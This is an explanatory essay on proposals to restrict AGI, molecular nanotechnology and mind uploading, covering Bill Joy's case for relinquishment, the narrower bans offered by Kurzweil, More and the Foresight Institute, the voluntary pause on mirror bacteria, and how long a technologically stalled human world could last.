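# Desirable futures and paths to them if AI, nanotechnology and mind uploading were restricted

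## The three technologies and what restricting them means

Some writers want governments to ban or tightly limit artificial general intelligence (AGI), molecular nanotechnology and mind uploading. AGI is a machine that can do any intellectual task about as well as a person. Molecular nanotechnology is manufacturing by machines that place atoms or molecules precisely, possibly including machines that copy themselves. Mind uploading means running a working copy of a particular person's brain on a computer. Writers who favour restriction fear that one or other of these could cause human extinction, or leave people alive with no say over their future.

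Restricting the three technologies would rule out some futures but leave open which of the others to pursue. *Absent Transhumanism and Transformative Technologies, Which Utopia is Left?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, asks readers to suppose that transformative technologies never arrive and to design the best world they can. It suggests that readers probably have little practice at this. It says that most people, when asked for an ideal world, think of whatever the newspapers covered in recent weeks, and that people who expect transformative technology may spend just as little time on changes that don't depend on it.

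### What the technologies are

"Human-level" is a loose standard for AGI, because people's abilities vary and machines already outperform them at some tasks. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building AGI, defines it by autonomy (acting independently), generality (coping with many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them competently). Full AGI combines all three at or above the level of the most capable people. A chess program is very competent in one field but lacks autonomy and generality.

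The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) explains that this definition doesn't specify what the intellect runs on. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which achieve things no individual could but are too loosely joined to count as one mind.

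The path from AGI to superintelligence might be short. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a still better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom (2009) pointed out in *The Future of Humanity* that this loop does not guarantee an explosion. Engineers and machines both make the easiest improvements first, so an explosion requires each round to add ability faster than the next round adds difficulty.

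Molecular nanotechnology is narrower than "nanotechnology" in its everyday sense. In *Engines of Creation*, first published in 1986, Drexler (2023) contrasts it with "bulk technology", which has handled atoms in large groups from flint tools to silicon chips. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, notes that the official American definition of nanotechnology also includes carbon nanotubes and scanning tunnelling microscopes, neither of which allows programmable manufacture of objects large enough to see. Drexler's idea centres on a machine called the assembler. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes his description of a factory smaller than a living cell, with conveyor belts inside and arms outside that build replicas of the whole. An advanced assembler might contain a million atoms and as many as ten thousand moving parts. It is still disputed whether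 anyone can build one.

Mind uploading, as Bostrom describes it in *The Future of Humanity*, takes three steps:

1. Microscopes slice and scan a preserved brain in sufficient detail.
2. Software reconstructs the network of neurons from the images and combines it with models of how each type of neuron behaves.
3. A powerful computer runs the whole structure.

Writers call the running copy an upload and the method whole brain emulation. Better scanners and larger computers reduce the neuroscience required, because someone who can copy every detail doesn't need to know which details matter. If the method works, the upload has the memory and personality of the original. Bostrom leaves aside whether the upload is the same person, or conscious at all, because uploads that could do the same work as people would transform the world either way. Experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025)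 did not expect emulation soon and thought it would likely come after AGI, if at all.

### Why writers group them

The best-known early grouping came from Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) grouped robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together, and treated uploading as one of the ambitions of robotics. He argued that all three share the danger of self-replication, because a machine that makes more machines can get out of control, whereas a bomb does its damage only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information, he wrote, while the newer technologies would require only knowledge, so small groups could use them.

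Uploads and AI systems are software, so once one exists, another copy costs almost nothing if a computer is available to run it. A self-replicating assembler would not need a host computer. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) imagines bacteria-sized robots that feed on dirt or other organic matter and multiply in the open.

Joy's point about knowledge may hold for nanotechnology, which, as Bostrom observes, needs neither rare isotopes nor large, conspicuous plants. But it has not held so far for the most advanced AI, because training those systems takes massive computation on specialised chips that a handful of companies make. Aguirre relies on this bottleneck when he argues that governments could enforce limits.

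The other reason for grouping the technologies is that progress in one helps the others. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) describes how nanotechnology improves computer hardware, which speeds AI research, while AI and faster computers help nanotechnologists simulate materials. Nanotechnology could also supply probes small enough to record what happens inside a living brain cell. Eth doubts that emulation will succeed without them, because neurons process much of their information at that scale and a scan of dead tissue shows structure without activity. But Sandberg and Bostrom, who published a technical roadmap for emulation in 2008, thought that automated electron microscopes combined with laboratory experiments on neurons could be enough.

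Superintelligence would have the widest effect of the three. Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to quickly develop any technology that people can now foresee, including molecular manufacturing and uploading. A world that banned those two but allowed superintelligence would therefore probably get all three. He also argued that the order matters. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both it and superintelligence, whereas a well-designed superintelligence that came first could help contain the dangers of nanotechnology. In 2003 he concluded that people should build superintelligence as soon as they could do so with great care, which is the opposite of what advocates of restriction want.

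### Example: a ban on AI alone

Suppose every government forbids programming or training artificial minds, and enforces the rule well. Brain research stays legal because medicine depends on it. A laboratory scans the preserved brain of a gifted engineer, reconstructs its neural network and runs it on a computer. This breaks no law, because nobody has programmed or trained an AI.

The laboratory now has an engineer in the form of a computer file. Bostrom estimates that copying an upload would take minutes or hours. If each upload made one copy of itself every hour, one upload would become 1,024 in ten hours. Uploads might also think faster than people. Eth reports that the economist Robin Hanson suggested a typical speed of about 1,000 times human. A thousand uploads at that speed would do a million person-days of thinking in a single day, or more than 2,700 years of work for one person. These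 figures illustrate an upper limit, because the laboratory would need enough computers to run the copies and much research has to wait for physical experiments. Still, Bostrom concludes that if uploading is feasible, the number and speed of uploads alone make an intelligence explosion realistic, even if no upload becomes cleverer than the original engineer.

The uploads would also weaken the ban. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) argues that because human brains can design AI, an emulated brain presumably could too, and that it could readily move to more and faster hardware, unlike a biological brain. Anyone willing to break the law could then use a large, fast workforce of uploads to develop AI.

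In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom predicted that efforts at emulation would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" even before they succeeded. Neuromorphic AI borrows some of the brain's working principles without copying any particular brain. Bostrom and Eth both regard it as an undesirable route because its builders could succeed without fully understanding what they had made. To close this gap in restrictions on AI, lawmakers would have to cover emulation and some neuroscience too, or define the forbidden technology by what it can do, regardless of how it was made.

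The gap matters more the longer the ban is to last. Emulation has its own technical bottlenecks, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, points out that stagnation in machine learning need not slow it to the same degree. The review also cites Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of roughly even odds of emulation by 2064. A ten-year halt on AI could probably leave out uploads, but a permanent one would have to cover them. Not everyone wants the gap closed, however. Eth would rather see uploads arrive before other forms of AGI, because they would carry human compassion and could take over making later AI safe.

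### How far AI had come by late 2026

AGI is by far the closest of the three. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that AI was contributing more and more to its own improvement, and later figures support this. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, though a later correction lowered some recent values by up to a fifth. By May 2026 METR had listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at sixteen hours or more, the point beyond which METR's tasks stop giving reliable measurements. Anthropic (September 2026), the company that makes Claude, estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in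 August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This estimate is less firm than METR's, because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and people still supervised the work. People disagree about whether any existing system counts as AGI, but a rule about AGI would already bind companies with products and customers, unlike a rule about assemblers or uploads, which would bind nobody yet.

### Kinds of restriction

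Relinquishment means deliberately giving up research on a technology because of its dangers. In its strictest form it is a permanent ban that no discovery or decision is supposed to end. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a reason to think such bans are very demanding. It holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compares research to pouring sand into a box, where the aim of the pouring decides which corner fills first, but the whole box fills if the pouring continues. He notes that the conjecture could be false if some capability is too hard to achieve or if nobody ever happens to develop it. If it is roughly true, a permanent ban on the three technologies would have to withstand steady progress in every neighbouring field, reach every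 country and underground group, and hold for tens of thousands of years.

A moratorium is a halt that lasts until someone with the authority to lift it decides to do so. It may look the same as a permanent ban at first, but its designers have to settle who has that authority and what evidence should count.

A conditional licence lets work continue only for those who meet its conditions. Aguirre proposes a tiered version for AI, in which developers of the most capable systems would have to give extensive guarantees of safety and control before building or releasing them, while makers of weaker or more specialised systems would face lighter oversight.

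A ban on particular designs keeps the technology legal but outlaws certain ways of building it. For nanotechnology, Bostrom lists several possible rules: machines could be barred from self-replicating, made to depend on a chemical not found in the wild, confined to sealed environments, or designed so that almost any mutation stops them working. These rules guard against accidents but do little to stop deliberate misuse, which Bostrom thinks is the greater danger.

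Actual proposals combine these kinds of restriction. Besides his licensing tiers, Aguirre wants hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI, and strict legal liability for anyone who combines high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence in one system. "Tool AI", which lacks that combination, would stay legal and could be very capable.

### End state, transition path and exit condition

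Besides what a proposal forbids, one therefore needs to know what long-run condition of the world it aims at (the end state), what steps would lead there (the transition path), and what must be true before the restriction lifts (the exit condition, which a permanent ban lacks).

Whether a restricted world is desirable is a separate question from whether it can be reached. In a forum post, *Why can't we accept the human condition*, H.F. described a world without AGI or uploading in which humans remain the dominant intelligent species on land for more than about 10,000 years, with no point at which the restrictions end. In January 2024, H.F. added a note withdrawing part of the idea, because permanently stalling technology no longer seemed realistic and even a long pause in AI development looked doubtful. H.F. did not say in the note that such a world would be a bad one to live in.

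Aguirre answers all three questions. His end state, at least for the foreseeable future, is a human-run civilisation with powerful AI tools. He proposes to reach it through the accounting of computation, caps, liability and tiered rules, first within countries and later between them. Humanity might eventually build more independent systems, but only once it has the scientific understanding and governance to do so safely, and only if humanity as a whole deliberately decides to. This exit condition is vague because he gives no test of sufficient understanding and identifies no body that could decide for everyone.

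### Terms for judging the outcomes

Much of the disagreement over these answers is about ethics. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A permanent ban that worked might itself meet the second condition, depending on what one thinks humanity's potential is.

The person-affecting view holds that outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people, often limited to those already alive. On that limited version, a ban that delays a cure for ageing by a century harms the people who die waiting, and happy lives that might begin later do not offset that harm.

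The total view holds that an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, whoever has it. On this view, the same century of delay is worthwhile if it makes a very large and happy future even slightly more likely. A commenter on *Why can't we accept the human condition* rejects both this calculation and its premise, arguing that value depends on the quality of lives, not their length or number.

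Lock-in is a state in which institutions or values become practically impossible to change, as when a world government uses mass surveillance to stop every attempt to replace it. Bostrom thinks a very stable political system of roughly this kind, with greatly increased powers of surveillance and population control, is one way technology could stay at a fixed level for a very long time. He also notes that a sufficiently horrible global tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential disaster even if the human species survived.

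## Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous research, and the narrower bans offered instead

Much of the debate over relinquishment goes back to an essay Joy published in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy had spent his career designing software and computer chips, and he thought the Industrial Revolution had improved everyone's life. But he began to worry in autumn 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that people would become robots or merge with them. Until then Joy had regarded intelligent machines as science fiction, but by 2000 he expected computers to be powerful enough to run them in about 2030.

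### Joy's argument

Joy's argument starts from self-replication. He had worked for years on computer networks, where a program that copies itself out of control at worst disables machines or takes down a service. An engineered germ or a self-copying assembler would do its damage in the physical world. Joy quoted Drexler's 1986 warning that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Nanotechnologists call this scenario "grey goo", and Joy thought a simple laboratory accident could start it.

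Joy was at least as worried about deliberate use by small groups, which he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". A device could be designed to harm only one region or one genetically distinct group, so an attacker would not have to be suicidal. Governments would also find the research hard to contain. Military laboratories had developed nuclear weapons in secret, but companies were developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics for profit, through many small advances that each looked sensible.

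Joy rejected the idea that people could defend themselves against such technologies in dangerous hands, or escape them by colonising space. He argued that colonisation would leave most people behind, and that the settlers might take the same dangers with them. Drexler had proposed defending the biosphere with an "active shield", a kind of immune system made of nanomachines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy objected that the shield could malfunction and attack the biosphere itself. He then claimed that shields against robotics and genetic engineering would also come too late or be as dangerous as the threat. This claim is weaker than his others because he identified a specific fault only in the nanotechnological shield. A vaccine, for instance, can protect against a germ without being able to destroy the biosphere.

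Joy saw relinquishment as the only option left, and wanted to achieve it "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He cited two estimates of the overall danger. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and Kurzweil, a self-described optimist, gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving. Neither figure is a measurement, but if the true risk is anywhere near them, a society could reasonably give up a great deal to reduce it.

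Joy's model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally. As he told it, officials realised that such weapons would take enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so the country would be safer if it never did the work. International conventions against biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) followed. He took the atomic bomb as a warning, since the Manhattan Project continued after Germany's surrender had removed its original purpose, and a plan to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency failed in 1946. He concluded that people have to stop dangerous work before a race begins.

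### The future he hoped for, and how to check compliance

Joy took his alternative to endless technical advance from the French writer Jacques Attali, who described four utopias that people have pursued at different times: Eternity, Liberty, Equality and Fraternity. Joy saw the hope of near immortality through robotics as a technological version of Eternity. He preferred Fraternity, in which each person's happiness depends on the happiness of others. He also cited the Dalai Lama's view that neither material progress nor the power of knowledge is the key to happiness. Joy thought people would still need meaningful challenges, but would have to find outlets for their creativity other than perpetual economic growth.

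Joy only outlined the society that would result from giving up this research. He did not describe its economy or politics, or say how much medical research would continue. He also gave no conditions for lifting the restrictions, though he thought humanity could better judge what to give up if it agreed on what it wanted and why.

Joy proposed checking compliance through an inspection regime like the one for biological weapons, but on a far larger scale and covering computer networks as well as laboratories. He thought companies would need new protection for their intellectual property before they would accept such openness. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even at great personal sacrifice.

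Joy usefully observed that any such regime is harder to verify when forbidden work is harder to tell apart from permitted work. His own proposal would therefore be hard to verify, as he partly admitted. Instruments can detect the radioactivity from nuclear tests, and military nuclear work was reasonably separable from civilian work, but genetics, nanotechnology and robotics do not have the same separation between military and civilian work. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy, but still called the problem soluble.

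### Kurzweil's "fine-grained" relinquishment

Kurzweil agreed with much of this. In public debates he often defended Joy against people who thought the dangers impossible. He objected to the remedy. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, asked at what level people should relinquish technology, and considered three:

- all of it, which he called neither desirable nor feasible
- whole fields, such as nanotechnology
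- particular dangerous designs within a field, which he called "fine-grained" relinquishment and supported.

He thought that a ban on a whole field would fail because a field consists of many separate projects. Many groups with different goals contribute to nanotechnology, for example, as part of a general trend towards smaller devices. Medicine depends on the same chemistry, physics and computing as the dangerous work, so a broad ban would deprive patients of treatments. It would also push the remaining research underground, leaving the expertise only to the least responsible people.

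He gave two examples of a fine-grained ban: engineers would not build machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment, or self-copying machines that contain their own copying instructions. Alongside these bans he wanted regulators, defensive technologies and computer-assisted police surveillance. In an article for *CIO Magazine*, part of which the Foresight Institute reproduced, he called the building of defences "a race" to which there was no alternative. He wanted progress to continue incrementally, with each step subject to market acceptance.

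Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up. People had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, yet he estimated the damage at much less than a tenth of 1% of the benefit that networks bring. He answered the objection that computer viruses don't kill anyone by saying that people would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat. This is probably true, but programmers improved their defences by studying thousands of attacks that did limited harm. If the first successful replicator destroyed the biosphere, nobody could learn from it.

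### More's reply: unenforceable or tyrannical

Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the transhumanist Extropy Institute, was harsher. In the institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promise wealth, medicine and military power. States had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. More concluded that a voluntary ban was a fantasy and that adding coercion would turn it into a "frightening dystopia". He left the argument about authoritarian control for a separate piece. His claim about coercion still has some force, because a ban on knowledge that any small group can use seems to require surveillance of every small group.

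More also compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a very large possible loss justifies a small sacrifice. The reasoning works only if the sacrifice is small and reduces the risk, and More denied both. He thought a global ban had practically no chance of succeeding, and that a partial one would raise the risk by disarming responsible people. He considered the sacrifice large because it would include deaths from disease and ageing, which he described as the extinction of human beings one by one.

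More also disagreed with Joy about values, and better evidence about risk could not resolve that disagreement. He wrote that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, he would not necessarily choose it, because he valued searching for knowledge and overcoming human limits more than survival alone.

Max More accepted fine-grained relinquishment as a way to reduce accidents, but he saw that reckless developers would refuse even narrow limits. He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster so that they would know how to defend themselves. This advice depends on defence being possible, and More and Kurzweil both rejected Joy's claim that it wasn't. Responsible groups should want to be ahead if they can build defences, but otherwise their progress mainly produces knowledge for others to copy.

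### The Foresight Institute's design rules

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler and Christine Peterson had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, had already drafted a narrower approach. In February 1999 it held a workshop in Monterey, California, to write guidelines for developers. The participants were still debating whether to publish the guidelines widely when Joy's essay appeared. They invited him to discuss the draft in May 2000, and he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance.

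In version 3.7, published in June 2000, the Foresight Institute set out rules for the machines themselves. One was a rule that Bostrom also lists, dependence on a substance not found in nature, which the drafters called an artificial "vitamin". In addition:

- no artificial replicator may be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment
- machines might copy themselves only on instructions broadcast from outside
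- any machine that stores its own blueprint should encrypt it, so that a copying error scrambles the whole blueprint and cannot produce a working mutant
- replicating systems should keep audit trails, and designers should consider programming an expiry date into their devices.

The drafters hoped for voluntary compliance, supported by insurance discounts and restricted access to advanced equipment. They pointed to the American recombinant DNA guidelines of the 1970s, under which privately funded laboratories voluntarily submitted their plans for review.

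They declined to endorse a treaty. They wrote that a 100% effective ban could in theory avoid the risks, but a 99.99% effective ban would leave development to the 0.01% who ignored it. The 0.01% would ignore their guidelines too, but under the guidelines everyone else keeps working on the technology and can build countermeasures. This argument therefore also assumes that defence is possible.

Jacobstein (2006) noted in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (sixth draft) that massive violations of the biological weapons treaty, Joy's favoured precedent, began almost as soon as it was signed. He thought limits on nuclear weapons had worked better, partly because the weapons require the scarce materials Joy had mentioned.

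### How the broadcast architecture works

Jacobstein defines an autonomous replicator as a device that contains the machinery to build another device like itself, a full set of instructions, and the means to read them. The broadcast architecture removes the instructions from the device. Instead, a central computer sends simple commands, such as to move an arm one nanometre to the left, and many tiny constructors carry them out. An early design by Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnologist who worked on the guidelines, used sound to transmit the commands. The constructors can't keep copying themselves after the transmission stops because they store no plan of themselves.

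Freitas and Merkle point out that every living cell, by contrast, carries its own blueprint. This is why a germ that escapes from a laboratory can go on multiplying. They call the broadcast design "inherently safe" because a constructor cannot function alone. A constructor without a stored blueprint can also be smaller and simpler, and its operators can quickly redirect it to make something new. Developers may therefore have reasons to choose the design even if they care little about safety.

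#### Example: a careful laboratory and a careless one

If a technician at a laboratory that follows the guidelines poured a flask of constructors down the drain, the constructors would do nothing, because they would receive no commands in the sewer and find none of the artificial vitamin they need.

A second laboratory wants a weapon and ignores the guidelines. Its engineers design a constructor that stores its instructions in its own memory. Nothing in the first laboratory's machines can prevent this. The engineers might also steal some of those machines, which would give them ready-made construction machinery, and build their own transmitter. Encrypted commands would slow them down, and the vitamin would confine the stolen machines to places where someone supplies it, until the engineers found a way to redesign them.

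The architecture therefore protects well against accidents, and fairly well against the misuse of machines that comply with it, but it does not stop an independent builder. Jacobstein likewise says that a sophisticated and determined adversary can get around most guidelines and built-in controls, and that defence may require active monitoring and an immune system. Such an immune system would be the kind of shield that Joy feared. Jacobstein accepts that an attacker could turn it against itself, but replies that the human immune system sometimes attacks the body too and is still worth having. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because an autoimmune disease harms one patient, while a shield that malfunctioned could harm the only biosphere we have.

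### What became of grey goo

In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, revised the picture that had alarmed Joy. According to the abstract of their paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, excerpted in Boing Boing (2004), manufacturing with nanomachines does not require self-replicating machines, or any machine that moves about, feeds on natural resources or mutates. Specialised tools fixed inside a "nanofactory" could make parts and join them into larger products. Jacobstein compared a tool removed from such a factory to a light bulb taken out of its socket, since both would be inert.

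Drexler and Phoenix argued that runaway replicators would not be made by accident, because making one would take deliberate and difficult engineering. They did not claim that such replicators were physically impossible. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that fear of them had hampered public debate and drawn attention away from serious issues such as strategic competition.

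The revision removes the risk of a laboratory accident from Joy's argument, but not the risk of a deliberate attack. It also means that a society could ban free-living replicators and lose little that it needs. But such a narrow ban would not cover the products of a nanofactory, which Jacobstein considers the main risk. These products could include tiny surveillance devices and large quantities of cheap, very strong conventional weapons.

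Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years. Kurzweil expected self-replicating nanomachines to take at least one decade and probably more than two. Chemists have since made molecules with moving parts and folded DNA into simple devices, but by late 2026 nobody had demonstrated a general-purpose assembler, let alone one that could copy itself in the wild. Relinquishment can't explain this, because research remained legal and the guidelines were voluntary. Jacobstein reported that industry found the guidelines harder to accept because they openly discussed long-term risks and possible regulation.

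### Relinquishing AGI

Joy's forecast about intelligent machines has held up better than his forecast about assemblers, which makes AGI the more pressing test of his proposal. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed proposed measures against the dangers of AGI and concluded that relinquishment was not viable. They knew of no general-purpose technology like AGI that people had given up for good, and saw no theoretical reason to expect that to change.

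Sotala and Yampolskiy examined the historical cases that advocates cite. The environmental writer Bill McKibben had mentioned China's renunciation of seafaring in the 1400s, Japan's of firearms in the 1600s, and the more recent decisions to abandon the pesticide DDT and ozone-destroying CFCs. They replied that the first two renunciations did not last, since China now has a navy and Japan fought in the Second World War. They also argued that AGI probably has no reasonable substitute, as DDT and CFCs did.

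They also reported that the sociologist James Hughes objected to using biological weapons as a precedent. The countries that gave up those weapons kept peaceful biotechnology, including vaccine research. A ban on AGI would have no comparably clear line between safe and dangerous work, a difficulty that Joy's rule about verification implies.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's conclusion applies less to moratoriums than to permanent bans, because a moratorium could count as a success even if the technology were taken up again after two centuries. They generally supported regulation, despite its difficulties, because they thought an arms race to build AGI would be one of the worst possible outcomes. They also mentioned the writer Gwern Branwen's point that chip factories would be hard to build in secret, which supports Aguirre's plan to regulate AI through its chips.

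### Mirror bacteria

The best recent example of scientists giving up a line of research is work on mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but life on Earth uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In 2000, More had set genetic engineering aside as an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and AI.

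In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists published a warning in *Science* titled *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules, so the bodies of people, animals and plants might fail to detect or destroy mirror bacteria. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them. The scientists thought that building such an organism was probably at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, unless compelling evidence showed that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Adamala stopped her own work towards a mirror cell.

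This is fine-grained relinquishment with a condition for ending it. The scientists did not ask chemists to give up mirror-image molecules, which may make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Their example counts against the view that researchers will always build whatever they can. But the circumstances were unusually favourable, and none of them applies to advanced AI. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, no company was selling a mirror organism, and most of the expected benefits were available without one.

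It is also an early test, because in October 2026 the warning was less than two years old, and the people who issued it had not expected anyone to be able to build a mirror bacterium by then. Scientists have also disagreed about how far short of a finished organism the work should stop. One disputed step is building a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine cells use to make proteins. It could make mirror-image drugs much cheaper to produce, but it would also solve one of the hardest problems in building a mirror cell.

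## A human world that stays as it is

A stricter proposal is that humanity never develop AGI, mind uploading or human enhancement, which means raising human abilities by biological or technical means such as editing embryos. The scientists who gave up work on mirror bacteria said what kind of evidence could lead them to resume it, but this proposal includes no conditions for lifting the ban. For thousands of years, people would live, age and die much as they do now. A future in which technology and the human condition stay near a fixed level is called a plateau.

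### Frienby's proposal

The forum post by H.F. (Hayven Frienby) describes a world without AGI, mind uploading, or life extension beyond the modest gains of modern medicine. Everyone would die within about 100 years of birth. Narrow AI, which handles only particular kinds of task, would stay near its January 2024 level. AI had advanced well past that level by October 2026, so governments would now have to withdraw existing systems as well as refuse new ones.

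H.F. valued safety from extinction and a life that accepts its natural limits, and argued that the best way to stop a hostile AI is never to invent it. H.F. wanted strictly enforced global bans on training advanced AI systems and a culture that accepts the traditional human condition, but did not say who would enforce the bans.

One commenter asked why a world without AGI must also give up longer lives, since people could still study ageing, only more slowly. H.F. replied that human intelligence may not be enough to solve ageing, and that the research could take centuries that an unstable civilisation doesn't have. H.F. also thought that the wish to escape mortality drives people towards dangers such as AGI. Doubt that research will succeed is a poor reason to forbid it, so the case for giving up life extension depends on this claim about motives, for which H.F. offered little evidence.

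Another commenter pointed out that the world H.F. described would still contain factory farms and suffering wild animals. H.F., who cared about animal welfare above other causes, agreed that people treat animals atrociously but doubted that AGI would treat them better. H.F. also saw no reason why growing meat from cells should require AI. Laws and diets could still change even if these technologies stopped advancing.

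H.F. later expressed doubts about feasibility, after discussions with commenters and others. One commenter had argued that individuals develop technology for money and prestige, and that consumers want the results, whatever anyone thinks about the human condition.

### McKibben's *Enough*

In *Enough* (2003), McKibben defended a similar end state for a different reason. He feared that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology would change people irreversibly and leave their lives without meaning.

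According to *Enough Already*, a hostile review in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, McKibben accepted that genetic engineering might one day cure cancers, prevent congenital diseases and lengthen lives. He opposed it anyway, because parents would choose traits such as mood and memory for a child who had no say. He also thought mortality gives time its meaning, since in an endless life no moment would be the right one for anything.

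The reviewer answered that nobody consents to the genes they inherit by chance either, and that genes determine less than McKibben feared. Identical twins have the same genes, yet according to the review, their intelligence, personality and weight have a correlation of only 60% to 70%.

McKibben wanted humanity to set the limits together, through politics. Reason's reviewer objected that rulers, not whole societies, made the decision in two of his precedents, China's retreat from seafaring and Japan's from firearms. Chinese emperors made it a capital offence to build a boat with more than two masts, and the samurai had good reason to keep guns away from peasants. McKibben's third example was the Amish, who decide among themselves which technologies to adopt. The reviewer thought this example weakened McKibben's argument, because the Amish live as they wish without stopping anyone else from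 using technology.

This objection has some force against a ban on genetic enhancement, because much of the effect falls on the family that chooses it. It has less force against a ban on AGI, because a superintelligence would affect even people who chose not to use it, such as the Amish. The argument for deciding collectively is therefore stronger for AI than for genetic engineering.

One can also share McKibben's values but think he would stop too early. The reviewer in *Not Enough (Yet)* found the posthuman future as unattractive as McKibben did but disagreed with his dismissal of the need for better science and technology. That view would suggest a plateau at a higher level of science and technology than today's.

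### Three scenarios from *Life 3.0*

The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible outcomes of AI development in his book *Life 3.0*. Going by the summaries that Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, gives, humanity survives without superintelligence in three of them:

- **1984:** a human-led surveillance state permanently bans certain kinds of AI research. People gain protection from AI but lose privacy and political freedom.
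- **Reversion:** people return to a pre-technological society in the style of the Amish. They gain a simpler life but lose modern industry, and with it the means to build AI.
- **Egalitarian Utopia:** humans, cyborgs (people with machine parts) and uploads live together peacefully, having abolished property and guaranteed everyone an income. They gain equality and security but lose private ownership.

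The surveillance state has the clearest way of keeping AI out, but according to the newsletter post *AI acceleration*, it could lock in a permanent global tyranny, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls a "world in chains".

Reverting to a pre-industrial society would cause a great many deaths, or at least prevent many births. By the figures Bostrom cites, world population did not reach one billion until about 1835, and a society without modern farming and medicine probably could not support today's population. It would also need a way to stop groups from rebuilding industry, but would lack modern tools for detecting them.

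Egalitarian Utopia isn't a plateau in H.F.'s sense, because it contains uploads. Sharing property would weaken the profit motive for building a superintelligence, but would not stop someone who wanted one for power or out of curiosity. This society would still need a ban, and it would have to enforce the ban against uploads who might be very good at AI research. (Tegmark's Gatekeeper scenario gives the job of prevention to a superintelligent machine instead.)

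### How long such a world could survive

Suppose humanity has the same chance p of destroying itself every year. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − p. To survive two years, humanity has to survive both the first and the second, so the chance is (1 − p) × (1 − p). The chance of surviving t years is (1 − p)^t.

| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
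| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

H.F. wanted the human condition to last more than about 10,000 years. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, only about one such world in 22,000 would last that long.

Nobody has measured the true risk of extinction. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% a year in his 2007 review of climate change, and others have borrowed the figure. The natural risk is much smaller. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) cites a study that puts it at probably less than 1 in 87,000 a year, which would give humanity about an 89% chance of surviving natural risks for 10,000 years. The main threats to a plateau would therefore be human-made ones that a ban on the three technologies leaves in place, such as nuclear weapons and engineered germs.

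If the yearly risk p is constant, the chance of surviving t years, (1 − p)^t, approaches zero as t grows, however small p is. Lasting safety requires the risk to keep falling, and to fall quickly enough. If the yearly risk starts at 0.1% and halves every century, later centuries add so little risk that the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 82%. If it instead falls to half its starting value in the second century, a third in the third, and so on, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 60%, but the chance of surviving indefinitely is still zero.

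The ban has to last too. If it also has a 0.1% chance of breaking down each year, the chance that humanity is alive and the ban is still in force after 1,000 years drops from 37% to about 14%.

### Bostrom's case against a plateau

Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. He calls a condition posthuman if it has at least one of several features, including a population above one trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, or psychological suffering becoming rare. A good enough cure for ageing could therefore take humanity from plateau to posthumanity without any AI.

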